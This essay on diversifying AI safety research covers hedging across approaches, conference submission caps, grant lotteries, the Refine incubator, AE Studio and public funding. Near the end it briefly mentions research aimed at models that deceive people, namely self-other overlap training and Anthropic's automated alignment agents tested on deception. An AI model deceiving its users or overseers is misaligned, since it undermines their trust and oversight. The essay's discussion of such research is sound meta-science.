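The number of approaches is a poor guide to how well a field has protected itself against being wrong. In the second row of the table, five different approaches all depend on the same assumption, so they all fail if it is false. Moving one team to an approach that doesn't need the assumption and is 30% likely to be sound raises the chance of success from 42% to 47%. The move is worthwhile even if the new approach is only 12% likely to be sound. If the new approach works only when the assumption is false, and is 60% likely to be sound in that case, the chance of success rises to 53%, because the new approach can succeed when the others can't.

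Safety research may be in a similar position. Arb Research's survey lists dozens of agendas, but many of them study existing models and would lose much of their value if the most dangerous systems turned out to work differently. Theory and systems designed to be safe from the start are the more obvious hedges, but they made up only about a tenth of the outputs. A sceptic could reply that the theoretical agendas don't reach even the 12% threshold, and nobody can prove otherwise because these probabilities are guesses.

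Lu and colleagues argue that neither publication records nor reviewers can reliably identify the research that will start the next wave of progress, so institutions should protect variety now. They want to "tax" concentration and give the most prolific researchers less power over other people's work. The difficulty of identifying that research in advance is a good reason to keep several approaches alive, but it also makes it hard to say which ones, or how many. They were also writing about computer science in general, where a breakthrough is still valuable if it comes ten years late. A safety method may be useless if it arrives after the system it was meant for.

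### How much time is left

A field with enough time can try approaches one after another instead of all at once. Suppose the approaches have equal and independent prospects, and the field has five research periods. If it puts all its teams on one approach, sees whether it works, and then moves on to the next, its chance of success after five periods is 82%. Keeping one team on each approach throughout gives the same chance, because every approach gets five attempts either way. With only one period, the chance is 56% if the teams are spread across the approaches and 29% if they all work on one. A short deadline is therefore a reason for the field to try several approaches at once, as long as they are ready to try.

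New approaches often aren't ready. Suppose one of the five approaches is mature and the other four are new. If the mature approach is sound, a team working on it has a 50% chance of finishing within two years and no further chance after that. If a new approach is sound, a team working on it has a 10% chance of finishing within two years and a 50% chance within ten. With two years left, putting every team on the mature approach gives a 29% chance of success, and spreading out gives 25%. The best split, with three teams on the mature approach and one on each of two new ones, gives 31%. With ten years left, spreading out gives 56% again.

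Nobody knows which deadline is correct. In this example, putting every researcher on the mature approach beats spreading them evenly only if the funder is at least about 86% sure of the two-year deadline. Fairly strong confidence in short timelines therefore justifies shrinking slow research, but not abandoning it.

The argument for concentrating is stronger for one team than for a field. Anthropic's interpretability team has frontier models to study and urgent incidents to investigate, so favouring work that will help soon makes sense, though Lindsey says the team is keeping some basic research on how models think and generalise. But if every team reasons this way, nobody prepares for the possibility that there is more time, or that today's models are a bad guide to later ones. A funder that supports much of the field is better placed to fund that preparation, because it benefits if any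 of its projects succeeds, while a researcher who takes on a project with a small chance of success will probably have nothing to show for it.

We can therefore judge the remedies that institutions have tried by whether they add serious attempts that could succeed when the leading approach fails. Adding topics, papers or people may not do that.

### New rules for conferences

Conferences have recently changed their rules, mainly to cope with a surge in AI-assisted papers, but the changes also affect whether researchers do better by writing many low-risk papers or a few ambitious ones. The boldest experiment is at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. For 2027, no author may appear on more than five submissions. Reviewers can see the authors' names, the organisers post every submission publicly, and an author of each paper must explain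 it in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use language models.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives three reasons for the changes. The organisers feared that they would receive too many papers to discuss properly, that more of the papers would be mediocre, and that speakers would not be able to answer basic questions about results AI had produced for them. A cap on submissions per author could also encourage variety, though that was not one of their aims. Suppose a theorist has time for either eight modest papers or four modest papers and one ambitious one, and each paper has a one-in-four chance of acceptance. Without a cap, the eight modest papers bring two acceptances on average and the mixed plan brings 1.25. With a cap of five, both plans bring 1.25, so a theorist with even a slight preference for the ambitious paper would choose the mixed plan. The cap does not affect the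 many people who would never have submitted more than five papers.

It also didn't prevent a surge in submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. The public list contains 1,665. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, so STOC grew faster despite its stricter rules. The comparison is rough, because AI tools were improving from month to month, and STOC might have received more papers without the rules. The organisers won't announce their decisions until February 2027, so nobody yet knows how the rules affected the quality or range of accepted papers.

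Some of the rules could work against unusual research. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow warns that the cap may hurt students whose adviser has used all five places. He also worries that the videos will count against non-native English speakers, and that authors may hold work back because everyone can immediately read a submission and build on it.

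According to the explanation of the policies, reviewers will mainly evaluate the paper. Yet STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A video might help Ben explain an unfamiliar method to reviewers who would otherwise struggle with it, but it might also give them a quick reason to reject the paper. Making authors' names visible again is a similar gamble, since reviewers may read a strange idea more patiently when it comes from a famous theorist than when it comes from someone they don't know.

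Machine learning conferences have chosen looser caps. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows each author 12 submissions in 2027, and ICLR allows 20. ICLR allows a researcher only one submission if neither they nor any of their co-authors has had a paper accepted at a major machine learning venue. If authors exceed the quotas, the organisers reject the excess papers at random. STOC's organisers report that ICLR's submissions still rose from about 20,000 to 60,000.

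The rule for newcomers could narrow the field, because a newcomer needs an established co-author to submit a second paper, and established researchers are more likely to work on the leading approach. The rule that authors who submit more must review more could also narrow what conferences accept, as the simulation by Lu and colleagues illustrated. Both rules apply regardless of topic and are reasonable ways to share out scarce reviewing.

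*Position-paper tracks*, which publish arguments about the field instead of new results, are a more direct way to give dissenters credit. One of the benchmark critiques described earlier was an ICML position paper. But AI can produce arguments as easily as papers. For its 2026 track, NeurIPS (2026) required people to write the text themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and made reviewers promise not to write their reviews with AI. Ben could get credit in such a track for arguing that the field should study logical rules, but not for studying them. A conference can also publish many complaints about its standards without changing how it judges ordinary papers.

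### Counting fewer papers

Submission caps do little if employers still count publications. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) says that computer scientists too often count papers, as deans are said to do. He recommends a statement in which a group of theory faculty urge hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also wants committees to test how well candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain a proof at a blackboard.

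This limit would weaken the case for many small papers more than STOC's cap does, because a fourth recent paper would add nothing to an application. It wouldn't necessarily make research more varied, since candidates who believe that the committee prefers work on language models will choose their three best papers on language models. It also might not get committees to read the papers. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each candidate to submit a single paper so that the committee could read it, and he isn't sure that the committee always did.

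Theorists are still arguing about what to change next. In November 2026, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio opened the *FOCS community survey* on how FOCS, STOC's sister conference, should review papers in 2027. The survey isn't binding and stays open until January.

### Grant lotteries

Funders can also leave part of the decision to chance. In a *grant lottery*, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some small grants for unusual ideas this way since 2013.

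For example, suppose a funder has 50 proposals and money for 10. Reviewers think 30 are good enough, including five unusual ones that they would rank between 11th and 30th. The funder would support none of those five if it followed the ranking, but an average of 1.7 if it drew lots among the 30. Reviewers would still decide which proposals enter the draw, though. In the medical competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, the most novel proposals scored so much lower than the least novel that many might not have qualified for a draw.

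A lottery also funds topics in roughly the proportions that researchers propose them. If nine in ten eligible proposals are about language models, about nine in ten grants will be too. A lottery could make a field narrower if applicants can enter as often as they like, because AI makes it easy to write another proposal on a familiar topic. Limiting each person to one entry would prevent this.

The greatest benefit of a grant lottery may be the evidence it produces. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so a funder that followed both groups for five years could find out whether a grant had kept people on an unusual topic or paid for work they would have done anyway. Studies of long, flexible grants in medicine couldn't separate the effect of the money from the funder's skill in choosing people. A safety funder could learn a good deal by allocating a tenth of its budget by lottery.

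### An incubator for new agendas

Safety researchers have tried to widen their field more directly. In 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran Refine, a three-month paid programme meant to produce researchers with their own agendas, radically different from existing ones. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* identified several obstacles for such people. Some thought they first had to master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning. Those who started alone got almost no feedback, because the Alignment Forum offered little even to established researchers.

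Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that the programme scored zero out of five by its original standard. Of the five participants, two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had moved to building up the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment. The participants did publish about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

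The organiser, Adam Shimi, blamed the recruitment first. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (a related online community), so most applicants had a lot in common. Advertising there was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have put more weight on whether applicants could generate their own ideas and cope with working alone. The programme, in his view, should have begun with a broad survey of the field and more attempts to find flaws in participants' theories.

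Five people are too few to show that the idea was bad. If each participant in such a programme has a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, a group of five will produce none 59% of the time. That outcome would be really surprising only if each participant's chance were about 45% or higher, which nobody should have expected after three months. The result is stronger evidence against recruiting from the usual places than against incubators.

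Shimi decided not to run Refine again, partly because other programmes had grown. MATS was training many new researchers, and the PIBBSS fellowship was bringing in people from other disciplines, though like Refine it had trouble with the disciplines furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. But readers of the post pointed out that MATS doesn't particularly ask for new agendas. Replacing Refine with MATS gave the field more researchers, who were more likely to continue their mentors' work.

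Shimi had also come to doubt the goal. Training people to find new directions leaves the hardest questions about alignment to them. This can pay off if there is plenty of time, but he thought he had a promising plan and should work on it directly. He faced the same trade-off as in the example with two deadlines when choosing how to spend the next year.

### A separate meeting and a company of long shots

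ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, instead gives people who already work on hard problems somewhere to meet. *The Field of AI Alignment* presents it as a small example of the separate community that Wentworth wants for them. He thought most attendees could see ways to attack the core problems and so weren't tempted to retreat to easier ones.

This is one participant's impression of a self-selected group. People who had found no way to make progress on the theory of alignment would have had less reason to come. Zollman's model gives some support for separation, because communities in it that share less information keep pursuing alternatives for longer. But a small group that mostly talks to itself can herd on its own favourite ideas, and outsiders will be slower to notice its mistakes. ILIAD's regulars at least disagree about Wentworth's diagnosis, which suggests that they haven't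 simply formed a rival camp around it.

AE Studio's whole strategy is to pursue neglected approaches. It takes "many shots on goal" because each idea may have only a small chance of mattering, but a large number together have a good chance. If the ideas fail independently, 20 approaches with a 2% chance each give a 33% chance of at least one success. But Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 people work on this agenda full-time. If they split their time evenly over 20 ideas, each idea would get less than one full-time person, which is too little to show that most new methods are worthwhile.

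The same entry lists three papers, though AE Studio has found errors in how the survey describes its work. One is about *self-other overlap*, which trains a model to represent itself and other people in similar ways, in the hope of making it less likely to deceive them. Another examines language models' statements about having experiences. Both topics are unusual, but they may not be useful. The developers of self-other overlap have said that they haven't shown it to be better than ordinary further training.

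AE Studio's choice of ideas may also be less independent than it looks. It argues that safety methods will last only if they also make models more capable, since developers will then want to keep them. Approaches that share an assumption like this can fail together. AI companies also already have the strongest incentive to do safety research that makes models more capable, so this is an odd way to find research they will neglect.

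AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, found that respondents doubted the field was on track, and used this to support its strategy of pursuing additional approaches. Those doubts could equally mean that the leading approaches need more people, or that the problem is very hard whatever anyone tries. The respondents' complaint that the field covered too few plausible approaches supports the strategy better.

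### Public money

Two British programmes have tried to widen the field with larger sums. One is Safeguarded AI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) programme on mathematical safety guarantees. It is a hedge in the strict sense, because a proof that a system will stay within set limits could hold even if nobody understood how the system worked inside. However, the proof depends on an accurate description of the world.

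The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project can help more simply by giving unusual proposals like Ben's another chance at funding. That benefit disappears if the project consults the same experts as the largest funder.

The two budgets don't show how far the programmes widened the field, because some of the money may support people who would have done the same work anyway. To find out, the programmes could compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, much as Miserocchi and colleagues did with authors at ICLR.

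Some alignment researchers think a very large public budget would do harm by attracting many people whose work is only loosely about alignment, and who would then set the standards for the next round of grants. Medicine can tolerate a lot of poor research because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no comparable test. Others reply that universities have long supported specialised research that politicians don't understand, and that secure posts let people follow their own judgment. They cite France, where the state pays for many permanent positions and pure mathematics is strong. The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of funding, since a sudden increase in short grants would reward quick results, while permanent posts would protect researchers who don't have results yet.

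### Letting AI try the alternatives

A field might not have to choose so carefully among approaches if trying one took very few resources. Anthropic tested AI agents as automated alignment researchers on ten kinds of misbehaviour. For deception, the agents' best method improved scores on safety benchmarks without making the model less capable. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a test with longer conversations, and it did better than ideas from experienced human researchers.

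With enough computing power, agents like these could try hundreds of methods that no student would risk a year on. But they need a score to improve, so they can search widely only where somebody has worked out how to measure success. Agents built on the same model may also overlook the same possibilities. They could therefore widen the range of methods while concentrating research further on problems where success is easy to measure. Human researchers would then add most by working on problems that have no score, where it is hardest to get a paper accepted or a grant renewed.
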